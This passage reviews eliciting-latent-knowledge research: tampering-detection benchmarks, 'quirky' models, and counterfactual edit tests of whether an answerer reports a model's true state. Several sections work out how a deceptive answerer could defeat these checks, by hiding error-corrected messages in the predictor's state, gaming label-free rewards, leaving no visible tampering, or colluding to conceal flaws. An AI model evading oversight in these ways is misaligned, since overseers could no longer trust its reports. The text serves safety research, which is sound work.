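The second step of the argument fails if the tester can look up what an edit did. In a simulation, a computer can run the edited version and record the result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs for this purpose. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector takes one to four actions, and a robber takes three to five. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

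In one program, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has replaced the code that reports the vault's shine and description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond after it is gone. The computer finds the true answer by checking whether the list still contains a diamond object at the end.

The researchers wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for the actions, which give thousands of possible actions once filled in. A tester could delete one line from a program, run it again and record the new answer without tracing the code, so the tester can use edits without working out their effects first. But all the tricks come from templates that people wrote, and anyone who follows the code carefully can get the right answer, so an answerer that reasons well in human terms would still pass.

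The label also describes the simulated vault, and the target model may have predicted the vault's contents wrongly. The labels in two of the four datasets are even less direct. In one, a story describes an AI's plan to make a profit, and the recorded truth is GPT-4's judgment of whether the plan would succeed. An error by GPT-4 would become an error in the expected answer.

#### Planted facts

A randomly planted fact challenges the third step instead, because an answerer cannot reproduce the tester's reasoning without the tester's private record. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers knew it because they had chosen it. They recovered it both from the model's outputs and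 from its internal computation.

Planted facts can rule out an answerer that only imitates human reasoning, provided the tester also keeps the text the same across models with different secret words, as Bersia and Gaintseva did.

Tests on facts the tester can edit cannot rule out an answerer that reads some facts and imitates human judgment about others. An answerer might correctly report a secret word, which is an ordinary word people already use, and still rely on human reasoning about the camera, where the target model's representation is much harder to translate.

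### Does an answerer generalise beyond the tester's labels?

The remaining reply is that an answerer that correctly reports facts people can set may also correctly report facts they cannot. Researchers can study part of this by giving the answerer labels only for easy cases, then testing it on hard cases whose answers they withheld. Two 2023 studies did this with models that are small by today's standards.

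#### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models that can answer correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. The models should answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers based on whether it is in the eastern hemisphere.

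Changing Alice to Bob changes the model's output but not the truth, so it is a fact-preserving edit for the question "Is this statement true?" There was also evidence that the models still represented the right answers, because probes trained on correct labels scored 0.862 for Bob's prompts and 0.867 for Alice's, where 0.5 is chance.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice in the prompt. The right answer and the model's output agree on these prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the right answer and the output can differ.

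The best type of probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The first probe therefore recovered

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the difference. Mallen and colleagues report 75%, presumably from unrounded scores, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The share varied widely between subjects, with 92% for hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews but 40% for science questions.

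Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe beat chance by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did, on the type of question used for training. A tester can apply this rule without labels for Bob's prompts. But the researchers proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better, so it might select the wrong layer in another model.

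Unlabelled examples of the hard cases did not help either. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labelled answers, recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions.

These results are good evidence that a probe can generalise to the truth when the alternative is to follow the model's output. They do not test the alternative in the numbered argument, because people can find the answers to all these questions. A probe for the truth would therefore get the same score as a probe for what a well-informed person would say.

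##### Later work on the names

Mallen and colleagues also built detectors to flag prompts on which the model might not be following the truth. The detectors learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, and the best ones distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95. But EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score using only the name in the prompt.

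Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. With Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse, or no better, on every dataset except one.

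None of the detectors worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was at least 0.89 for every kind of arithmetic but only 0.53 for review sentiment, even though the model had learned to treat the two characters differently on that task.

This weakness affects the detectors more than the truth probes, since the name "Bob" does not reveal whether a particular statement is true.

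#### Measurement tampering

The benchmark by Roger and colleagues is closer to the original problem because its measurements can differ from the truth. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The diamond data has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. A detection method can use every measurement but not the true labels of the untrusted programs. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random faked one.

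One method uses cases where tampering has partly failed. If measurements of the vault show a diamond's shine but not its hardness, a tester can recognise that something suspicious has happened without knowing how it happened. The method trains a probe to separate such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applies it to cases where every measurement looks good. A probe that had learned only to detect disagreement between measurements would score about 0.5 on these cases, because their measurements all agree.

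The results varied between the four datasets:

- **Diamonds.** Four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close these methods came to a probe trained on the true labels, with one passage saying that none came close and a summary saying that all four did.
- **Stories about profit targets.** The probe for partly failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means that they tended to rank faked successes above real ones.
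- **Rewritten texts.** The task is to tell whether a text met a particular condition, using features of a rewritten version as measurements. The probe for partly failed tampering clearly beat the baselines but did not match a probe trained on the true labels.
- **Program correctness.** The measurements are test results, and a faked success is a wrong program that passes its tests. No method clearly improved on the simple baselines.

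A poor score on the last dataset is only weak evidence against the methods. The target model scored 0.77 at predicting individual measurements there, compared with 0.97 on the diamond programs, so it may not have represented the truth well enough for any answerer to report it. The last two datasets also contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence.

The idea could help with the transistor attack. If corrupted memory affected one camera and not another, the tester would know that something was wrong without understanding the physics. This would only work if the attack sometimes failed visibly, and if its failures and successes looked similar inside the target model. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, no system was trying to avoid detection. A system that did try might learn to leave no visible failures.

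*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than the general case of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Evaluation awareness seems closer to the general case, because a model's belief that it is being tested isn't measured by several instruments that can disagree.

#### Testing on whole kinds of case

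Results for lie detection are less encouraging. Anthropic's researchers cite *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark on which detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. One possible reason is that the detectors were trained on lies the model had not produced itself, and so learned the wrong features.

To measure this kind of failure, Anthropic's researchers collected lies from models in 12 settings, trained detectors on half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest. A tester could split edits the same way, for example by choosing an answerer using edits that cover the lens and then testing it on edits that use software exploits. This is a much harder test than a random split like the one Devbunova used for the repaired probe.

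If an answerer did well on many unfamiliar kinds of edit, the tester would have some reason to trust it on an attack that nobody understands. The strength of that reason depends on whether the attack is just another unfamiliar case for the answerer. But an answerer that reasons in human terms would also do well on the unfamiliar edits, because somebody understood each kind well enough to supply the expected answer.

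## Can a model propose the edits that the tester cannot?

The predictor may represent an attack that no person understands well enough to write an edit for, so a model with access to the predictor's knowledge might be able to write the edit. In 2022, Abram Demski proposed letting the answerer choose a change to the target model's internal state. In *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* (2024), Jacob Pfau proposed searching for a change to the input text instead.

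### Demski's proposal

Demski's idea won one of ARC's prizes, which went to proposals that survived every counterexample ARC had listed up to then. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Run the predictor on an input and let a person question the answerer about it.
2. Pick a question *Q* and an answer *A* that differs from the one the answerer gave. The person can suggest the pair, or the tester can draw it at random.
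3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the answerer reply *A* to *Q*.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
5. Ask the answerer various questions about the new state, and let the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

Let *R*(*q*, *s*) be the answer to question *q* on state *s*, and let *d*(*s*, *s*′) be the size of the change from *s* to *s*′. Step 3 is a search for the state *s*′ that minimises *d*(*s*, *s*′) while satisfying *R*(*Q*, *s*′) = *A*. The answerer begins step 5 with no memory of the change.

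Suppose the diamond is safe, and the tester requests a state in which it is gone but the predicted video stays the same. A direct translator can find where the predictor represents the diamond and change that representation. It then reads the new state and reports that the diamond is gone and that something is wrong with the camera.

A human simulator's answer cannot change if the actions and the video stay the same, so step 3 finds no solution. If the tester allows the video to change, the search returns a state in which the camera records a theft, which is a larger change than the request needed. A more capable answerer might have learned enough about the predictor to propose a proper change but still answer questions by simulating a person. In step 5 the simulated person sees an ordinary video, so the answerer reports that the diamond is safe, which contradicts the tester's request.

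The tester expects the diamond to be gone because they asked for that, without reasoning about the scene. An answerer therefore cannot find the expected answer by reproducing such reasoning, and the request is not part of the state that the answerer reads. The tester has this advantage however complicated the scene is.

However, the advantage covers only the answer that the tester specified. A person has to judge the other answers by their plausibility, and the real consequences of an unknown transistor effect may look implausible. Demski suggests averaging over the causal stories that people consider possible, but this would still penalize an honest answerer if the predictor had learned a story that people find unlikely.

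The answerer's replies also determine which change counts as a solution in step 3. If the answerer is unreliable, the diamond may still be there in the new state. The test therefore checks whether an answerer stays consistent under changes it helped define, in the hope that only a direct translator can.

#### Changing the state or changing the input

Demski's test changes the numbers inside the predictor, so it is not strictly a counterfactual input test. A reader commenting on a later post that explains the proposal asked what would go wrong if the changes were limited to the input. The post's author replied that an input affects the answers only through the predictor's state. Every input change is therefore a state change, but some states do not correspond to any input.

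Limiting the method to inputs adds no power, but the author saw no reason it would fail, apart from the problems the original version already has. The smallest input change may be larger than the smallest state change, which could make it harder to pick out the direct translator. But an input edit always puts the predictor in a state it could reach in ordinary use, and people can read the edit.

### How an answerer could defeat Demski's test

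ARC's first objection is that a small change may not exist. Changing one answer is easiest if that answer depends on a few fixed variables, as it might in a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. ARC does not expect predictors to be organised like this in general. A predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language, with each claim's position depending on when the predictor added it. An answerer would have to search the whole list, and deleting "the diamond is on the pedestal" would leave behind other claims derived from it.

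Recomputing the later steps may not correct the rest of the state, because a predictor need not compute events in the order they happen. For example, it may infer from an empty pedestal at noon that somebody broke in at eleven. If the tester changes the state so that the diamond is on the pedestal at noon, recomputation may erase the break-in, even though returning the diamond would not change the fact that somebody broke in.

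In ARC's other counterexample, the answerer checks one fixed part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the answerer simulates a person watching the video. If the signal looks altered, it decodes the alteration as a description of the request, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering questions about that situation, so its answers fit the request perfectly.

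Searching for the smallest change makes this worse. A ten-bit message can identify one of 1,024 possible requests, while an honest change might have to alter hundreds of numbers, so the search will choose the message. On ordinary inputs, where nobody has altered the signal, the answerer remains a human simulator and misses any tampering that a person would miss.

An answerer could also make a large, visible change, so that simulating a person gives the requested answer. The tester can block this by requiring the video to stay the same, but that does not stop a hidden message.

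#### Do the proposed repairs work?

An answerer that always looks for messages in the same place might be detected, but it could spread them across the state. To counter this, the tester can add small random noise throughout the predictor after the change to try to erase any message. The tester does this many times and penalises an answerer if noise disturbs its answers more on changed states than on real ones.

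An answerer can protect a message from noise by repeating it. Suppose the noise flips each stored bit with probability 0.2, and the answerer stores every bit 15 times and takes the majority. It then misreads a bit about 0.4% of the time and recovers all ten bits about 96% of the time. Noise may even hurt the direct translator more than the human simulator, because the direct translator's answers should change if the noise alters what the predictor represents. A human simulator could keep its answers steady by including a description of the original state in the message.

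The tester could also penalise the answerer for each place it changes. In the example, the repeated message takes up at most 150 places. That is suspicious if an honest change needs 20 places, but not if it needs 1,000, as it might when the predictor spreads each fact over much of its state.

Another repair uses several independently trained answerers. One makes the change, and another answers the questions without access to the first one's code. If the answers contradict the request, at least one of them is a human simulator, but the tester does not know which.

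Penalising both members of a failing pair can still help over many random pairings. Suppose a share *t* of the answerers are direct translators, and a pair passes only if both members are. A direct translator then passes in a fraction *t* of its pairings, and a human simulator never passes. If *t* is zero, every pair fails and the tester can't tell which answerer is better. ARC similarly objects that choosing answerers that agree with one another can only help if some of them are already direct translators. Independent answerers might also converge on the same code or learn to read each other's codes.

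A third possibility is to compress the changed state before a second answerer reads it, which should remove a message unrelated to the prediction. The message could survive if the answerer encoded it in changes that affect the prediction.

Each repair makes a message harder to send, but none rules it out. The danger is greatest if training rewards answerers for passing, because training could then produce a code. A tester could instead use the procedure only in a final audit. Failing the audit would be a reason to discard the answerer, but would not show how to build a better one.

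### Pfau's search for revealing inputs

Pfau starts with a model that has learned of a subtle flaw that people would overlook in a plan, program or argument. Asking the model for criticism may not reveal the flaw, because it has learned to write reviews the way people do. Rewarding it for convincing criticism may not help either, since training cannot reward a criticism that the model never produces.

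In Pfau's main example, a paper claims that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, cannot do the planning that certain tasks require without written reasoning. Its code trains a small transformer that fails at such a task even when given filler text such as "123456789…", which provides extra computation but no reasoning to read. A reviewing model calls the paper trustworthy. But the result depends on the positional encoding, which is how the network tracks word order, and a better encoding would make the task solvable. The reviewing model has learned this without the human reviewers having learned it.

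The ideal edit leaves the paper alone and puts the better encoding into the code. The reviewing model must then do one of two things:

- It calls the edited version untrustworthy. This conflicts with its approval of the original, and the difference between the two versions directs the reviewers to the encoding.
- It calls the edited version trustworthy. The reviewers run the code, the transformer solves the task, and the paper's claim turns out to be false.

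The reviewers need a way to find the edit and an experiment they can run, but they do not have to know beforehand that the encoding matters.

#### The score

Let *x* be the original input, *x*′ a candidate edit, and *y*′ the altered judgment, which is "untrustworthy" in this case. The search looks for the *x*′ with the highest value of

log P(*y*′ | *x*′) + log P(*x*′ | *x*) − log P(*x*′).

The first term is high if the model gives the altered judgment on the edited input. The second is high if the model assigns the edited input a high probability after reading the original. The third subtracts how probable the edited input would be without the original, so that an edit does not score well just because it is ordinary text. Together, the last two terms measure how much more probable the edited input becomes once the model has read the original.

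The table uses invented numbers for four candidates in the paper-review example.

| Candidate | Altered judgment | Likelihood after reading the original | Likelihood alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better positional encoding | −0.1 | −30 | −905 | 874.9 |
| Random errors in the code | −0.1 | −75 | −945 | 869.9 |
| An unrelated bad paper | −0.1 | −880 | −890 | 9.9 |
| Exact copy of the original | −6 | −1 | −900 | 893.0 |

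The unrelated paper scores badly because reading the original hardly makes it more likely. The better encoding scores above the random errors because the model has learned how encodings relate to one another. But the exact copy scores highest, although we learn nothing from it. Pfau restricts the search to edits that change the judgment, and this restriction has to be a firm requirement or carry extra weight to rule out the exact copy.

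The first term also favours only one of the two outcomes in the paper-review example. If the reviewing model approves both versions, log P(*y*′ | *x*′) is low, and the search may drop an edit that would have exposed the false claim once somebody ran the code. Pfau suggests showing both versions to a weaker but trusted model and including the edit's effect on that model's verdict in the reward, which could keep such edits in the search.

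A commenter also pointed out that the search might accept gibberish. If a word such as "avocado" has a log-probability of −10 both with and without the original, the last two terms cancel and the word is not penalized. Pfau replied that the third term can have a small weight *c*. With *c* = 0.1, the two terms sum to −10 + 1 = −9. The trusted model provides a further check.

#### Edits that pass for the wrong reason

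A high-scoring edit may not be useful. A meaningless input might exploit a quirk of the model, or an edit might change the judgment for a reason that everyone already accepts, such as when it replaces a sound software library with one that has known security flaws. Pfau would deal with these cases by rewarding edits that the auditor finds interesting.

The search may also select edits that change too much. A later version of the paper's code would probably have a better positional encoding, but also other improvements from the same period. The model may therefore assign a much higher probability to a general update than to a change in the encoding alone. The reviewers would then have trouble telling which change mattered. Pfau suggests sampling many edits and seeing which feature keeps recurring.

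#### The authorship experiment

Pfau tried the score on a different task, identifying who wrote a text. Language models are much better at this than people. In an informal test in late 2022, GPT-3's first three guesses included the right author for about 15% of new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers.

The original text was a paragraph by Ajeya Cotra about how training on human feedback could lead to an AI takeover. GPT-4 rewrote it 25 times in the style of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, and a smaller model, Llama-2-13B, supplied the authorship probabilities. Pfau compared the rewrite that looked most like Yudkowsky's work with one that also stayed close to the original. The first was more than 50% longer than either the original or the second. The second was closer to Cotra's text, and Llama-2-13B still gave a 99% probability that Yudkowsky had written it.

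Pfau got some new ideas about Yudkowsky's style but does not consider the results strong evidence that the score is useful. The experiment fixed the type of edit in advance, so it did not test whether the search can discover an unknown feature. Pfau also judged the results personally, without having read much of Yudkowsky's work. Pfau proposes a better test as the next step. It would use a judgment known to depend on a subtle feature and check whether edits to that feature score better than uninteresting ones.

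#### Are the most useful edits too improbable?

The same commenter doubted that the method could extract knowledge that people lack. A person rewriting the code would not make most of the changes that could fix a flawed experiment, so log P(*x*′ | *x*) would be extremely low for the edits that the tester wants.

Pfau replies that an edit can begin improbably and still score well overall. If *x*′ is a Spanish translation of an English text, the first Spanish word is improbable, but the model soon predicts the rest easily. The same may be true of many fixes that no person would think of. Pfau adds that a model trained to produce high-scoring edits could find some that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

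The first part of this reply works best for long edits that follow a pattern. A one-line change leaves the model no later text in which to make up for the initial surprise, though Pfau expects a direct search can find single changes with little compute. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how well a trained model would explore, and Pfau calls testing this a priority. The commenter also warned that if people would never discover a flaw, the model that judges inputs and the model that proposes edits could both conceal it. Pfau is less worried about this if the judging model stays fixed while the other trains.

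### How often are model-written edits wrong?

Researchers already use models, such as Claude in the CHIVE system, to write edits for less ambitious tests. The models' error rate depends heavily on the task, since swapping a pronoun is much easier than finding the smallest change that reverses a decision.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used the model gpt-oss-120b to write edits for testing probes. Each edit was supposed to change one attribute of a text and leave another alone. After automatic checks, two judge models compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which or which attribute should have changed. The table also includes an older set of edits written by people.

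| Intended change | Written by | Edits | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of the person in a biography | model | 1,561 | 93% |
| First person in a product review | model | 1,083 | 68% |
| Negation in a product review | model | 1,427 | 58% |
| Opinion of the food in a restaurant review | people | 210 | 41% |

For restaurant reviews, Klein could compare the judges' verdicts with labels from five people per text. In a sample of 529 edits that deliberately included many failures, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones. Screening raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%.

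Some wrong edits are also accepted. Klein had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 accepted edits to product reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 2% of the first-person edits and 12% of the negation edits as wrong, while GPT-6.1 rated 14% and 22% as wrong. Adding a negation caused the most problems, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary", which weakens the praise. These rates are uncertain because the two models agreed on only 73% of the edits and no person checked them.

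Bad edits distorted comparisons between probes less than they distorted the measured size of an effect. Klein ranked probes by how strongly they responded to the attribute they should have ignored, and the ranking was similar whichever edits the judges accepted. But on the restaurant reviews, the strongest response among the most accurate probes fell from 1.15 to 0.89 times the gap between positive and negative reviews when only accepted edits were used.

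Edits to whole papers and to images have had similar error rates. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) is closest to Pfau's example because it used models to edit papers and test automatic reviewers. Human annotators judged 88% of the edits to the papers' logic correct and 91.3% plausible. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), 87.9% of the cases checked had a correct image edit and an accurate description of it. But putting a known flaw into a sound paper is easier than finding an edit that exposes a flaw nobody has noticed.

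#### Edits that have to change a decision

Models do much worse when an edit has to be small and reverse an answer. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested six models on making such edits to medical cases. Only 228 of 900 edits (25.3%) were valid. The most common failure was a medically reasonable change that left the answer the same. Another 26% of the failures changed the case too broadly.

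*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model does better when the decision is its own. The researchers used questions with so few possible inputs that they could run every one. In one task, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to change those details to reverse its own prediction.

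When seven models were free to make any change, they reversed their income predictions 97% of the time on average, but usually changed far more than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, o3 often proposed the largest house the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate on income fell to 36%. Over all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 14.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 70B made no visible attempt in its written reasoning to predict its own behaviour, and telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

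These models are old, and larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability. The tasks differ in an important way, since replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review can reverse the verdict even if the model has no precise idea of where its classification changes.

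Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A tester who picks the most sensible-looking edits may therefore favour those that fit human reasoning over those that reveal what the model relies on.

#### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

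The usual safeguard is to screen the edits or send them back for revision. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus can mark an edit as impossible instead of forcing one, and Claude Sonnet judges the remaining edits and discards those that fail. *iFlip* (2026) instead gives the editing model feedback over several rounds, which balanced keeping edits small with making them succeed better than the methods it was compared with.

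If an edit only has to change a model's output, the tester can run the model again and discard every edit that fails. This would have caught all the unsuccessful edits in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. If the edit has to change a hidden fact, rerunning the model doesn't show whether it worked, so a judge has to be capable enough to work out from the text what the edit did. In CHIVE, the model that writes the edits is far more capable than the one it investigates, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that the investigator of a frontier model could only be about as capable as the frontier model itself.

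Screening may also remove the edits the tester most needs. Klein's judges rejected half of the correct edits to restaurant reviews, where changes are easy to see. An edit that turns off a transistor attack might look like a pointless change to a few harmless commands, and a judge that does not understand the attack would have no reason to keep it.

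## What happens when answerers are trained to pass the test?

A tester who can score an answerer on pairs of inputs can also use the score as a training reward. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed such rewards that need no labels. These rewards could in principle work even for tampering that nobody understands. One group of proposals rewarded answers that vary with the target model's state, and another penalised answers that change sharply when the state barely changes.

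### Rewards without labels

Two inputs can lead to the same predicted picture of the diamond even though a thief has taken the diamond in one of them. In that case, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two inputs. This suggests rewarding answerers whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an answerer that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the picture. It picks each story with the probability a person would assign to it.

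Such an answerer can score higher than an honest one. Suppose the diamond is gone in a share *p* of the states that produce this picture, while a person who sees the picture gives theft a probability *q*. For two of these states drawn at random, the direct translator gives different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the random answerer does so with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.2, these are about 4% and 32%. The random answerer scores higher whenever the person's estimate is closer to one half than the true share is. Picking a story also adds little computation to simulating a person.

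Other entrants wanted to reward information instead of variation. They would reward the answerer when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. But an answerer could pass information through its choice of words. If the tester restricts the wording, the answerer could still encode information in its answers to questions that the visible evidence leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The tester can drop irrelevant questions like that one, but still needs to ask whether somebody has tampered with the camera, which the evidence also leaves open.

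Sam Marks proposed penalizing an answerer for giving very different answers on nearly identical states. Suppose a robber makes repeated attempts to put up a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes one second and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and is the first to fit between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator's answer changes from "missing" in the first nine attempts to "safe" in the tenth, and the penalty would catch that jump.

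The penalty works only if similar states describe similar situations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the fact. An honest answer then has to change abruptly, so the penalty falls on the direct translator. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because events can be abrupt too. A ball that just clears a hill ends up far from one that just fails to. ARC found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator reliably does better than the human simulator.

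### What labelled edits add

Labelled edits specify in advance how the answer should change, which a reward for sensitivity does not. On a pair where the edit removes the diamond, the random answerer with *q* = 0.2 answers "safe" and then "gone" 16% of the time, and "gone" and then "safe" equally often. A reward for sensitivity counts all 32% as successes. With labels, both answers are marked wrong in half of these cases, so training discourages random variation. The tester can also use labels to identify when a jump is correct, which a penalty for discontinuity does not allow.

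This training pressure applies only to answers about facts that the tester can label. An answerer could learn to report covered lenses correctly and still simulate a person when answering other questions.

ARC considered two other sources of labels. The first was a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that the answerer would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than any in the series, who would still miss some tampering. The second was to train the answerer in simulations, where a computer records what happened. An answerer that translates directly in a simulation might not do so in the real world, and ARC thought it would be too difficult to build a wide enough range of realistic simulations.

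### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

Researchers have trained models to answer whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, which anyone can measure. The CHIVE system, which finds odd behaviour and tests prompt edits to explain it, produces labels for this training in bulk. Karvonen and colleagues made about 37,000 training questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the right answer to half of them was "yes". Each question follows one of the model's own conversations and asks whether an edit would change a particular behaviour. Claude Opus investigated the smaller model. The larger model investigated itself, because if Opus had investigated it, a gain might only show that the model had learned a stronger model's judgment.

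The researchers then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, a user describes a dispute and adds a verdict such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole." In the other, an exam question comes with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In both tests, the model has given an answer that agrees with the hint and must say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the published rates of correct and false alarms. For comparison, it includes Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

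| Target model | Test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Disputes | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam questions | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Disputes | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Exam questions | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" almost every time, and the large one almost never did. Training gave both some ability to tell the cases apart, but the large model still answered "yes" in only 11% of the disputes where the user's opinion had mattered. The large model's scores separated the cases better than its printed answers did.

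On the exam questions, hints pointed to a random option, sometimes the correct one, so an answer that would have stayed the same without the hint was more likely to be correct. A predictor that knows the subject can also use an answer's correctness as a shortcut for guessing whether the hint changed it, which probably helped Opus.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On the disputes, the trained Qwen3-8B said the user's opinion had influenced its answer in 84% of the cases where it had and 82% of those where it had not. Both figures were 1% before training, so the model had learned to cite the opinion whether or not it had mattered. Across both tests, the accuracy of the larger model's explanations rose from 59% to 68%. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors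 but misled strong ones.

### Training the written reasoning

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They run the model on a question with a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts that model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, often by stating that the cue decided the answer. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

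For planted cues, Hase and Potts multiply the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies correctly by the same share for uninfluenced answers, then take the square root. A simulator that always predicts "influenced" therefore scores zero. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained on edits that a language model wrote freely, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not at all on general exam questions.

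How well the training carried over depended on what was new in the test:

- **New subjects.** Training a smaller model on exam questions with cues raised its score by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions it had not trained on.
- **New cues that favour an option.** On six cues absent from training, gpt-oss-120b reached 81%.
- **Cues that argue against an option.** Another model trained on four of these and learned its training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%.
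- **A different source of edits.** Skill learned from planted cues did not transfer to freely written edits, or the reverse.

Hase and Potts also moved the cue into the second version of the question, so the model had to explain how a cue would affect it before seeing one. The model could talk usefully about a cue it could see, but now it had to guess which one the tester would add. Its reasoning might discuss a comment that marks the right answer, for example, when the test used a professor's opinion.

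### Predicting an effect and reporting a state

An answerer can correctly predict the effect of an edit without reading the model's state. For example, anyone who knows that language models tend to defer to professors can predict what happens when the professor is removed from the input.

One way to tell whether a trained model answers from its own state or from learned facts about its behavior is to train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model draws on its own state, it should beat the second. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each in turn as the target, and both times the other model did as well as the one trained on data about itself. The training had evidently taught facts about the target's behavior that another model could learn equally well.

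On a narrower task, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found the opposite with the same two model families. After both models were trained to predict how removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answers, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour may be fragile, or learning to predict a broad range of behaviour may take so much data that neither model had yet learned to use its own state.

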